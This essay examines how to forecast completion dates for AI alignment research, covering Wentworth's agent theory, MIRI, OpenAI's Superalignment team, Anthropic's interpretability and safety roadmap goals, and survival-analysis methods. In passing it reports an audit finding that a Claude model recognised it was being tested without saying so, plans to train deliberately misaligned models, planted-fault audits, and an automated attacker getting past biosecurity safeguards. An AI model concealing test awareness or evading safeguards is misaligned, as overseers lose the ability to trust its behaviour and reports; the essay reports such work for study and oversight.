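In 2022 Wentworth wrote that theory was progressing considerably faster than expected and practice slightly slower. He noted that this pattern can mean a theory is losing touch with reality, but thought the difference too small to worry about. From late 2023, he and his colleague David Lorell spent three to four months trying to move quickly from theory to practice by building an image editor. It was meant to change a picture by changing the matching concepts inside an image-generating network. They tried the easiest method at each step, hoping either to succeed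 quickly or to learn from the failure. The editor didn't work very well, they learned little from it, and they came to regard the project as a major mistake.

In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell also estimated that they would have to become three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. Wentworth thought this plausible because working with Lorell had already about tripled his own output. He didn't say which schedule he meant. If he meant the five years left of the original eight, the work would take another 15 to 20 years at the existing pace and finish between 2039 and 2044. If he meant the roughly ten years that he then thought most likely before AGI, as one reader understood it, the work would take another 30 to 40 years at that pace.

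### A forecaster who corrects himself

Wentworth allowed for the planning fallacy. He described the eight years as his inside view and his published odds as an outside view, with room for bad surprises. Better than even odds of beating an event 10 to 15 years away imply a P50 of at most about 10 to 15 years, which is at most 1.3 to 1.9 times his inside view. Applying the National Ignition Facility's ratio of 3.9 for its physics would have turned eight years into 31.

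Because of the correction, he had expected things to go worse than his gut feeling suggested, so he became slightly more optimistic when the first year's results matched it. But he had made the eight-year estimate by gut feeling and was now judging progress the same way, so their agreement was weak evidence. The algorithms were late, and they were the only result with a date that an outsider could have checked.

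Much of his optimism also rested on the hope that other researchers would soon adopt a common approach and speed everything up. By 2024 he had largely given up on that, and he and Lorell now expect to do more of the work themselves. His original odds assumed more help, as a forecast might assume funding, so a longer estimate couldn't protect him when that assumption failed.

In *The Plan*, he also considered the obvious reference class, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had worked on the same subject for years. He expected to go much faster because he thought MIRI had asked slightly wrong questions. For example, MIRI had studied agents that copy themselves as a problem about proof systems, whereas he saw a starting point for a theory of evolution, which could be tested against real organisms. His approach may well be better, but he had no finished projects from which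 to estimate how much time it would save.

### MIRI's programme

MIRI's 2014 agenda gave no completion date, but the institute forecast each year how much progress it would make. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists these forecasts alongside the institute's own grades for the results. On its scale, 1 means limited progress and 5 means sizable progress.

| Research area | 2015: forecast → result | 2016: forecast → result | 2017: forecast |
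|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about mathematics, and learning about a world that contains the learner | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 |
| How an agent can trust a smarter successor | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 |
| Tolerance of designers' errors | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 |
| Specifying what people value | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 |

Five of these ten forecasts were exactly right, and the overestimates and underestimates among the rest added up to the same amount, so the forecasts show no general optimism. These totals are only a rough guide, because MIRI warned that three 1s don't equal a 3. The biggest surprise, on trusting a successor, came mostly from methods developed for reasoning about probability, so progress in one area unexpectedly helped another. Work on tolerating errors, which is closer to what an engineer would need, fell two points short of the forecast in both years.

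MIRI graded itself, though, and it could forecast one year's progress without knowing how much work remained. The closest it came to estimating the total was a remark in the same post that alignment might need a major multi-year research investment, and that this might be nearly enough.

In 2017 MIRI started a second line of work alongside its 2014 agenda. It wanted new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and direct than those of machine learning, and it built software to test its ideas. Its *2018 Update* (2018) called it "very possible" that this research would clear up enough confusion before anyone built AGI. The update gave no date, but it reported that nobody on the team expected the research to die out soon, which was its one testable prediction.

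The project lasted about two more years as MIRI's main effort. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes its director, Nate Soares, as writing that the project had "largely failed", although some staff were still trying to rescue it. Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since MIRI's yearly spending had grown from $1.65 million in 2015 to about $7.4 million in 2020. Soares couldn't tell whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. The difference matters to a forecaster because a better team could retry a badly executed idea on a similar schedule, but researchers would have to start over if the theory was wrong.

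MIRI then wound down its theory programme in stages. In January 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities, because it thought the field very unlikely to solve alignment in time. Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had come to believe that people should first enhance human intelligence, for instance through brain emulation, and leave alignment to the smarter people this produced. On that view, the date of a theory of agents depends on when brain emulation or some other enhancement arrives. The Agent Foundations team left in mid-2024 to continue as independent researchers. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports six new papers, all from its technical governance team.

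Calling research "too slow" compares the date the theory will be ready with the date it will be needed, and either estimate can change. In its *December 2020 Newsletter*, MIRI reported less concrete progress than it had expected, which is evidence about how long the theory takes. When the Agent Foundations team left, MIRI instead cited the rapid progress of AI. That may be a good reason to stop the work, but it isn't a reason to raise an estimate of how long the theory will take to mature.

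### Other theorists

One reader of the January announcement thought that researchers could still solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. By this reader's count only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original line of attack, many of them with similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance supposed to carry light, until Einstein did without it. The small number of attempts is a fair reason not to conclude that the problem is hopeless. It doesn't support ten years in particular, and Einstein is an example that people remember because he succeeded. (A later section turns to estimating the wait for an idea of this kind.)

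Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda tries to build a theory of agents from the mathematics of learning. MIRI named infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, among its most interesting public work of 2020. Kosoy thought infra-Bayesianism would let learning theory address many problems that had seemed incompatible with it, but the announcement gave no date for solving them. Dalrymple's roadmap later included a dated test of infra-Bayesianism, the Super Mario demonstration, which nobody built on time.

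Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns as the brain does, plans one year at a time. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) reviews 2026 and sets out plans for 2027, aimed at the same basic danger he has been writing about since 2019. A yearly plan is easy to check and hard to get badly wrong, but adding up several doesn't give a completion date.

### Why progress is hard to measure

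MIRI called its goal "deconfusion", which it explained as being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. In its 2018 post, it gave the example of infinity, which puzzled the best mathematicians of 1700 but which students can now learn to handle. Soares complained that such results are hard to publish because they usually sound obvious once stated. MIRI had also decided to keep most new results private, partly in case they helped people build more powerful AI. It accepted that this would make it harder for donors to judge whether the work deserved support.

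Wentworth publishes far more, yet his results are hard to score too. The main one is a theorem about what he calls natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about the same environment but may think in different terms, and ask when one agent can be sure of translating its concepts into the other's. A concept qualifies if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

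- Different parts of the environment each reveal it. Any small region of a gas at rest shows roughly the same temperature.
- It accounts for everything those parts have in common. Once you know the temperature, the molecules in one corner tell you nothing more about those in another.

Without further assumptions, no weaker conditions would guarantee a translation. In 2025 Wentworth said this result was arguably the only rigorous foothold anyone had on the core problem.

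Readers disagreed widely about how much the 2025 update achieved. One thought the theory too simple and probably useless, because it generalised from a few examples. Another guessed that 10,000 people in history had added at least as much as Wentworth to our understanding of concepts. The first reader objected to that figure, if it meant contributions to alignment, and ranked Wentworth third among all thinkers on the philosophy of alignment. Both thought that most of the work remained.

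Theorists sometimes find that a proof fails, and their standards for success can rise. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that would have let them use a cleaner version of their theory without making it less general, then added to their post on *Natural Latents* that the proof had a fatal flaw. In 2022 Wentworth reported that an experiment on a small image network had worked "quite well". He later said that the disappointing image editor had been about as successful, but that by then he wanted to move one person's head in a picture, whereas before he would have accepted any natural-looking change.

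Some checks are harder to dispute. In the 2023 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth described testing ideas on a simulated solid object that a computer can store as connected particles, a grid of filled cells, or a mesh. A good theory should give the same object in each case. He also hoped to turn any success with the image network into a simple product, because customers could tell whether it worked without following the mathematics. The 2025 update lists open problems, such as finding the general form of high-level laws like those for gases and electrical circuits. A forecaster could fix that list today and count how many of the problems Wentworth and Lorell have solved by the end of 2029, with outside mathematicians checking the proofs.

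Wentworth would object to judging the programme by its products too soon. He compares it to building a mile-high tower in 1600. The quickest way would have been to study materials and the strength of beams first, and build the tower only near the end. Anyone measuring the height of towers would have seen no progress for most of that time, whether the research was succeeding or failing. The smaller tests matter because they can help tell which is happening.

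### The value of an unfinished theory

Both programmes can be defended even if they are never finished. Wentworth argues that even partial progress on abstraction would make it easier to see what is going on inside AI systems and to know which failures to look for. He plans to keep working on theory until AGI seems 18 to 24 months away, and to use the remaining time to put together a makeshift method. MIRI's favourite example of partial progress is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Soares wrote that researchers couldn't write down any theory of how to do this, even in principle, a few years earlier.

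This is a good argument for funding the work without a completion date, and for some purposes it makes the date less important. A mathematician who wanted to know whether such probabilities make sense already has a useful answer, but an engineer who wants a safer AI system does not. Soares said that machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction and weren't meant to.

Wentworth's version of the defence is easier to test, because it requires somebody to turn a half-finished theory into a working tool at short notice. The image editor was a small test of this, using the theory as it stood at the end of 2023. After three to four months, he and Lorell had no usable tool. A longer, less hurried attempt might do better, and in late 2024 they were already working on another project with an image network.

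## Alignment goals with deadlines set by AI companies

Few agent theorists publish completion dates, but the companies that build the most advanced AI have published several for alignment work. These companies have far more money than any group of theorists and can test ideas on their own models. In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people.

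### Superalignment

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to have such systems align more powerful ones. To trust the first system, they would need a training method for tasks too hard for people to judge, and automatic searches for bad behaviour and its causes inside the model. Finally, they would train misaligned models and test whether their methods detected the misalignment.

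In a footnote, OpenAI set a strict completion criterion: solving the problem included convincing machine-learning and safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that it had been solved. An outsider could check this by asking the researchers, but OpenAI didn't say how many would have to agree.

The team lasted ten months. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members.

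OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received close to that amount. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until mid-2026 without breaking its promise. The same source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

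To meet the original deadline, OpenAI would have to finish the whole plan and convince other researchers by July 2027. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully automates its own improvement and stays aligned. It now aims to have an automated AI researcher, which could also work on alignment, by March 2028. The 2023 plan depended on this tool, which is now due eight months after the original deadline for the whole plan.

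Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has built something similar for narrower problems. Its paper *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude trained other models to do better on public tests for ten kinds of alignment failure, such as violating privacy. Claude found fixes for all ten that did not make the models less capable. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic gave Claude the problem from the Superalignment team's paper, which was how to use weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones. But Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and better scores on tests of known failures would not meet the criterion in OpenAI's footnote.

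### The 2027 interpretability goal

Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside an AI model from the numbers it computes. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, announced in *The Urgency of Interpretability* the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay, he bet that a true "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, would exist within five to ten years, that is, between 2030 and 2035. The goal is a little easier to achieve than the MRI, but the main difference is that 2027 is a target and 2030 to 2035 is a forecast.

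The starting point in 2025 was modest. Anthropic had found 30 million features, patterns that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, which would mean researchers had identified at most about 3% of them. In one exercise, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

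The tools have since improved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method in which one copy of a model learns to describe another model's internal numbers in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not said so. According to Anthropic, by October 2026 all its recent system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) included interpretability evidence.

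Regular use of the tools doesn't show what share of problems they miss. For the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's safety case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods, which include more than interpretability, would detect a higher risk.

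The goal is also hard to score because "by 2027" could mean the start or end of that year, and because nobody can tell whether a tool finds most problems without knowing how many there are. A forecaster could instead ask whether, by 31 December 2027, auditors using only interpretability tools will find at least 80 of 100 faults that outsiders have hidden in current models, with no more than ten false alarms.

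Some leading researchers have meanwhile lowered their ambitions. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now worked directly on specific safety problems. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead". Nanda now favours a mix of methods, including probes, which are simple detectors trained to recognise a particular pattern inside a model.

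Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding models, but now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Another is that Anthropic needs to investigate incidents such as cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. These reasons concern urgency more than difficulty, and the change may help with the 2027 goal, which requires detecting problems rather than fully understanding models.

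Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, thinks the outlook is much better than many researchers feared. Their pessimism rested partly on superposition, the theory that models pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Amodei writes in his essay that superposition blocked progress for a while. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early image model made sense, but 99–100% did after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the same size and training data. If this holds for the largest language models, full understanding may be closer than Nanda thinks. However, Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron does is not the same as spotting a deception that involves thousands of them.

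### The automated research intern

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a livestream in October 2025 that it was "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). Headlines soon omitted the word "plausible", as in Bellan's *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (2025).

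On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had judged this by its own metrics. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That fits "under human direction", and an employer might expect to do the same for a human intern. OpenAI met the goal on time by its own definition, which was reasonable.

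It also reported that its research staff ran AI agents for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

OpenAI's 2028 goal, an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment under human supervision, leaves more room for interpretation. In September 2026 people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. Unless OpenAI says beforehand which of these decisions the system must handle, it could claim to have met the goal with a system only somewhat better than an AI research intern.

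### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic also keeps a public list of dated safety goals, its Frontier Safety Roadmap. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company describes the roadmap as "ambitious but achievable".

| Goal | Date | Result by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find ways round safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October 2026 |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Done, reported on 8 July |
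| First phase of long-term security projects | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Broadly done |
| Systematic checks that Claude's training and behaviour follow its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |

The goal with the clearest test went best, with a schedule ratio of about 0.7. Anthropic compared an automated attacker with people offered rewards for getting past its safeguards against biological weapons. The attacker matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, taking 24 to 48 hours instead of weeks or months. When Anthropic set the goal in February, it had only "moderate confidence" because the goal was a research problem, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

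The retired goal was the only one listed under alignment. In the May version, Anthropic planned to review its training data systematically and test its assessment methods on deliberately misaligned models. It later stopped the routine data review because the review had found nothing that existing checks missed. It ran the tests, but less extensively than planned. Anthropic is now reconsidering which alignment goals are most useful. It still promises to keep the published principles up to date, but has set no new deadline for the rest.

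### Why companies miss dates

A company can miss a date because the work was harder than expected, because it withdrew resources, or because it changed its aim. Only unexpected difficulty is direct evidence that the work takes longer than people thought.

A forecaster should record the Superalignment team's effort as ten months of work with less compute than promised before the company stopped it, rather than as four years of failure. The case shows very little about whether four fully funded years would have been enough, but it does show that a public promise from a rich company doesn't guarantee the funding.

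Loss of resources and a change of aim can be hard to tell apart. After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach based more on testing current models than on developing theories for future ones. They may have lost interest in the team's work before they cut its compute, or the dispute may have been personal. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts can be true, but the sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment. Once Sutskever was gone, the team had nobody influential enough to secure chips, and a list of research tasks would not include that risk.

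Anthropic delayed its security projects by four and a half months because it moved the resources to other security work that it thought would do more good sooner. Neither this delay nor ARIA's decision to cancel its machine-learning work is a reason to raise an estimate of how long the original work would take.

Nanda now thinks the technical barriers to full understanding are too high. A forecaster who trusts his judgment should lengthen the time estimate for that goal or assign a lower probability to anyone ever reaching it, though simple probes could still be ready on schedule.

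### Companies and small groups

In August 2026, the top 10% of OpenAI's researchers by AI agent use each consumed more than $7,000 worth a day at customer prices. MIRI's entire 2020 spending, about $7.4 million, would cover that level of use by roughly four people for a working year. OpenAI has given a similar amount, $7.5 million, to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research, and says its contribution helps make the fund one of the largest of its kind.

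But a company can always find another use for its chips. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model that month, the model's share of one kind of training fell by 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. An alignment team inside a company has to compete with other projects for chips every quarter. MIRI's donors could also withdraw their money, but MIRI did not have to compete with chatbot training for it.

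Companies and small groups also have different reasons to publish dates. OpenAI's 2023 announcement was also a job advertisement, and a four-year plan to solve a famous problem is attractive to applicants. Anthropic says it publishes goals partly to make its departments work together. Dates chosen for these purposes are targets, and may be earlier than anyone's honest forecast. Companies also benefit when customers and governments believe that their safety work is succeeding, while a small group mostly has to convince its donors.

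Company goals are often easier to define than those in agent theory, since researchers can run an attack or a detection test on an existing model. But outsiders usually have to rely on the company for the results. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. By contrast, any competent mathematician can check Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents without permission, even if nobody can say how much of the alignment problem it solves.

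## Estimating the wait for an idea nobody has had

In December 2025 Wentworth was still looking for the next step in his theory of abstraction. A forecaster can't correct the planned duration of a step that nobody has thought of. Overrun data don't help much, because they come mostly from projects that began with a known design. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 projects, including bridges, dams, power plants and railways, all of which engineers knew how to build.

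Such data also leave out most projects that never finished. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured actual costs at completion, so they could not record overruns for unfinished projects. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) did include unfinished facilities, but only those at least 75% complete, because by then planners usually know most of the risks. A team that lacks its central idea can't say what percentage of the work it has done.

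### Cancelled and unfinished projects

Statisticians call a case censored when they know how long it has lasted without success but not how long success would take. Cancelled projects and projects still running are both censored.

| Project | Years of work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Solved |
| B | 9 | Solved |
| C | 15 | Solved |
| D | 12 | Cancelled |
| E | 20 | Still running |

The Kaplan–Meier method uses all five projects. One succeeds in year 6, which leaves 80% unsolved. One of the remaining four succeeds in year 9, which leaves 60%. Project D drops out in year 12, which leaves two projects but doesn't change the unsolved share. One of those two succeeds in year 15, which halves the share to 30%. The P50 is therefore 15 years, whereas the median of the three successes alone is 9. There is no P80 because the unsolved share never falls to 20%.

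This method assumes that project D, if it had continued, would have done as well as the other projects still running in year 12. If the funder cancelled it because it was making no progress, even the 15-year estimate is too short. The infusion-pump team earlier counted abandoned projects as never finishing, which is right for estimating whether a programme will deliver. Censoring is better for estimating how long a problem takes if people keep working on it.

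### The hazard rate

The hazard rate of a problem is the chance per year that somebody solves it, given that it is still unsolved. The simplest estimate divides the number of successes by all the years of work, including those on censored projects. The five teams had three successes in 62 years of combined work, which gives a rate of about 5% a year and an average wait of 21 years. Without projects D and E, the rate would be 10% and the average wait ten years.

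A hazard rate can change over time. *Human life is unlimited* (2017) considers three possibilities for people over 110, whose yearly risk of death might rise without limit, stay the same or fall with age. The yearly chance that an open problem is solved could follow any of these patterns. It rises if each failure brings researchers closer, stays the same if good ideas arrive by chance, and falls if researchers try their most promising approaches first.

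### A rule for an unknown rate

Nobody knows the rate for an idea that is still missing, so a long run of failure suggests that the rate is low. Bayes' rule shows how much the forecast should change. If a forecaster already knew that the rate was constant and exactly 5%, ten years of failure would not change the forecast.

Call the rate λ and suppose that, before any work begins, every value of λ seems equally likely. This is a uniform prior. If the rate is λ, the chance of T years without success is e^(−λT), so after T years of failure each possible rate deserves a weight in proportion to that number. Multiplying by T makes the weights add up to one. The chance that the problem stays unsolved for another t years is the average of e^(−λt) over those weights:

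∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × T e^(−λT) dλ = T / (T + t)

After ten years without success, the chance of still having no answer ten years later is 10/20, or 50%. The chance of waiting more than another 40 years is 10/50, or 20%. The P50 wait always equals the time already spent, and the P80 wait is four times that. The P50 matches Turchi's version of the fusion joke, in which the reactor was always as far away as the programme was old.

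Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, reached the same formula from an older rule for estimating the chance of success in repeated trials. They imagine a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. If the decade counts as one trial, the old rule gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade. If it counts as ten one-year trials, the chance is 52%. The answer shouldn't depend on how the decade is divided, so they make the trials infinitely short, which gives a chance of 50%.

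The average wait under this rule is infinite because the probability of a very long wait, though small, falls too slowly as the wait gets longer. A funder therefore can't budget for the average, but it can decide in advance when to stop. If a problem has gone unsolved through ten years of work and the funder will pay for at most C more years, the expected length of further funding is 10 × ln((10 + C)/10) years.

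| Funder stops after | Chance of success by then | Expected years of funding |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 6.9 |
| 20 years | 67% | 11.0 |
| 40 years | 80% | 16.1 |
| 90 years | 90% | 23.0 |

The chance of success in the coming year falls with each year of failure, from 9% at the outset to 5% after ten more years and 2% after forty.

### Objections to the rule

The rule is far too optimistic about young programmes. After one year of work, it gives an even chance of success in the second. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when we have good reason to expect a long wait, or when the programme has run for much less time than the forecast covers. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* makes a similar criticism of Gott's rule, which uses the same formula. If we know how long such things usually last, the prior should reflect that.

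Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, does this in a forecast of when AI will match people at virtually every cognitive task. In effect, the forecaster starts with N imaginary years of failure, where N is the median wait expected before anyone begins. The chance of still having no answer after t more years becomes

(N + T) / (N + T + t)

Davidson lists 11 ambitious technologies that scientists set out to build and eventually did, with a median time of 75 years. After ten years of failure, setting N = 75 moves the P50 from ten years away to 85 and lowers the chance of success in the next decade from 50% to 11%. Even 75 years may be too short, because the list contains only successes. In *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a discussion of the work, Davidson acknowledges that the list omits many failed projects.

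The start date is also arbitrary. Agent theory is 12 years old if it began with MIRI's 2014 agenda and 5 if it began with *The Plan*, so under the simple rule the median wait is either 12 years or 5. Counting from Shannon's 1950 description of a chess program would give 76. A sceptical prior makes the choice between the two recent dates matter much less. With N = 75, the median wait is 87 years if the field began with MIRI's agenda and 80 if it began with *The Plan*.

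Another objection is that the rule ignores visible progress. In May 1998 the Human Genome Project was 7.6 years old and had finished 6% of the sequence. The rule would have given a median date of late 2005 and a 20% chance of finishing after 2028. But the planners could see that the cost per base had fallen as intended, and they met their own criterion in April 2003. Checking progress can also lengthen a forecast. Davidson notes that the method gives too high a chance of success in the next few years when existing systems are plainly far from the goal. The rule is therefore most useful where progress can't be measured, as in much of agent theory, and least useful for something like brain mapping.

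A programme may also need more than one missing idea. Suppose it needs two, and different people have looked for each for ten years without success. If the two searches are independent, the chance that both succeed within the next ten years is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Needing both ideas raises the P50 from 10 years to 24 and the P80 from 40 to 85. Davidson found a much smaller effect for AI, but assumed only that at least one necessary advance was still missing, which allowed for the possibility that just one remained.

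### Counting researcher-years

Ten years of work by three people is weaker evidence of difficulty than ten years of work by three hundred, so a forecaster can count researcher-years instead of calendar years. If people have spent R researcher-years on a problem without solving it, the chance that it will remain unsolved after another r researcher-years is R / (R + r).

If ten people have worked in a field for ten years, they have put in 100 researcher-years. The P50 comes after another 100 researcher-years and the P80 after another 400. The dates depend on how many people work on the problem from now on.

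| Future size of the field | P50 | P80 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks to 5 people | 20 years | 80 years |
| Stays at 10 | 10 years | 40 years |
| Grows by 10% a year | 7 years | 16 years |
| Doubles to 20 at once | 5 years | 20 years |

Davidson counts each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial, because nobody knows even roughly how much work the goal requires. A field that grows at a steady rate therefore gets a steady number of trials each year. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with about 4% for American research as a whole. Accounting for this faster growth raised the central estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

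Counting effort also makes very early start dates matter less. People have tried to automate work since ancient times, but Davidson estimates that the roughly 7,000 years before 1956 should count for only as much as 140 to 220 modern years.

The table assumes that twenty people cover twice as much ground as ten, which is doubtful when an idea is missing. New researchers may repeat what others have tried or need years of training. One reader of MIRI's announcement thought the few original attempts at alignment shared many assumptions. If so, ten newcomers with different assumptions might shorten the wait more than the table suggests, and ten students of the existing researchers might shorten it less.

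### How long conjectures stayed open

The best data on waiting for ideas come from mathematics, where the dates of both the question and the answer are usually known. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked in 2020 which were still open. Using the Kaplan–Meier method, the group estimated that about half of the conjectures were still open 117 years after they were posed. The data fitted a constant chance of resolution each year, which works out at about 0.6%.

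In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) studied 144 conjectures, of which 60 had been resolved and 84 were open. They estimated that 1% of open conjectures are resolved each year, a rate at which half would remain open after 69 years. They doubted that the data could support any firm conclusion, because the large growth in the number of mathematicians hid how quickly a fixed number of them would solve problems.

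Hisano and Sornette also criticise a forecast that left out censored cases, meaning problems still unsolved. In 2010 Arbesman and Courtland used 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50% chance that somebody would settle the "P versus NP" problem by 2024. (The problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.) A reader objected at once that they had looked only at solved problems. Hisano and Sornette put the chance at 41%. But a rate of 1% a year gives 41% over the whole 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed, to 2024. By 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, so the same rate leaves only an 11% chance for the remaining 12. The problem was still unsolved at the end of 2024.

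Lists of solved problems make waits look short. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) dates several conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. The first four listed took 60, 78, 8 and 24 years to prove, an average of 42.5.

Even the studies that count open problems have a biased sample. Conjectures become famous partly by resisting proof, so Wikipedia probably omits many that mathematicians settled within a few years. That makes the measured rate too low for a new problem. On the other hand, the studies count a disproved conjecture as resolved, whereas a proof that an alignment method can't work would end the programme without delivering anything usable. A conjecture is also a precise question, and agent theorists are often still looking for the right question.

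At AI Impacts' rate, the chance of success in the next ten years is about 6%, compared with 50% under the simple rule for a ten-year-old problem. For a missing idea in agent theory, 6% may be too low because so few people have looked for it, but the 50% figure doesn't account for how rarely ambitious research succeeds that quickly. Davidson gave the conjectures the least weight of his four reference classes because proving a theorem has little in common with building a technology.

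### Why the old rates no longer hold in mathematics

Both studies measured how fast people solved problems with little or no help from AI. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point for AI in mathematics to the summer of 2025. In a later test called First Proof, AI models working with varying degrees of autonomy solved more than half of the problems. AI has since proved conjectures that are far more famous.

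More people have also started working on open mathematical problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website for mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems, where many users became active in autumn 2025. One of the most prolific commenters, Wouter van Doorn, works for a customer-support contractor and never finished a master's degree in mathematics. An estimate could account for the extra people by counting researcher-years, but nobody knows how many researcher-years to count for a day's work by an AI model.

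The rapid progress of the first months isn't a reliable guide to the future rate either. According to Scientific American, most of the early help models gave with the Erdős problems was a kind of literature search, although they also produced some original proofs. Literature search will stop adding to progress once the forgotten solutions have been found. Models will also tend to solve the easier problems first, which will slow progress on the rest, though better models will speed it up.

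### From discovery to use

Maturation time also includes everything that happens after somebody has the idea. In medicine, *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a study of prominent discoveries that clearly promised a treatment or means of prevention. Only 25% had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. The median time to the first highly cited human study was 24 years, but that figure covers only the minority of discoveries that reached patients.

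People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice. *How long does biomedical research take?* points out that three studies got this number by measuring different, though overlapping, parts of the process. The range matters more to a planner than the average. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* lists a study of drugs in which the time from enabling research to market ranged from 11 to 67 years, with a mean of 28.

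Patents give shorter times, partly because a patent can come long before a product. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) found that patents cited research on how people use computers an average of 10.5 years after its publication. Science|Business's *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) reports a much lower figure for projects funded by the European Research Council. But patent applications had cited only 40% of those projects by then, and the average will rise if they later cite some of the others.

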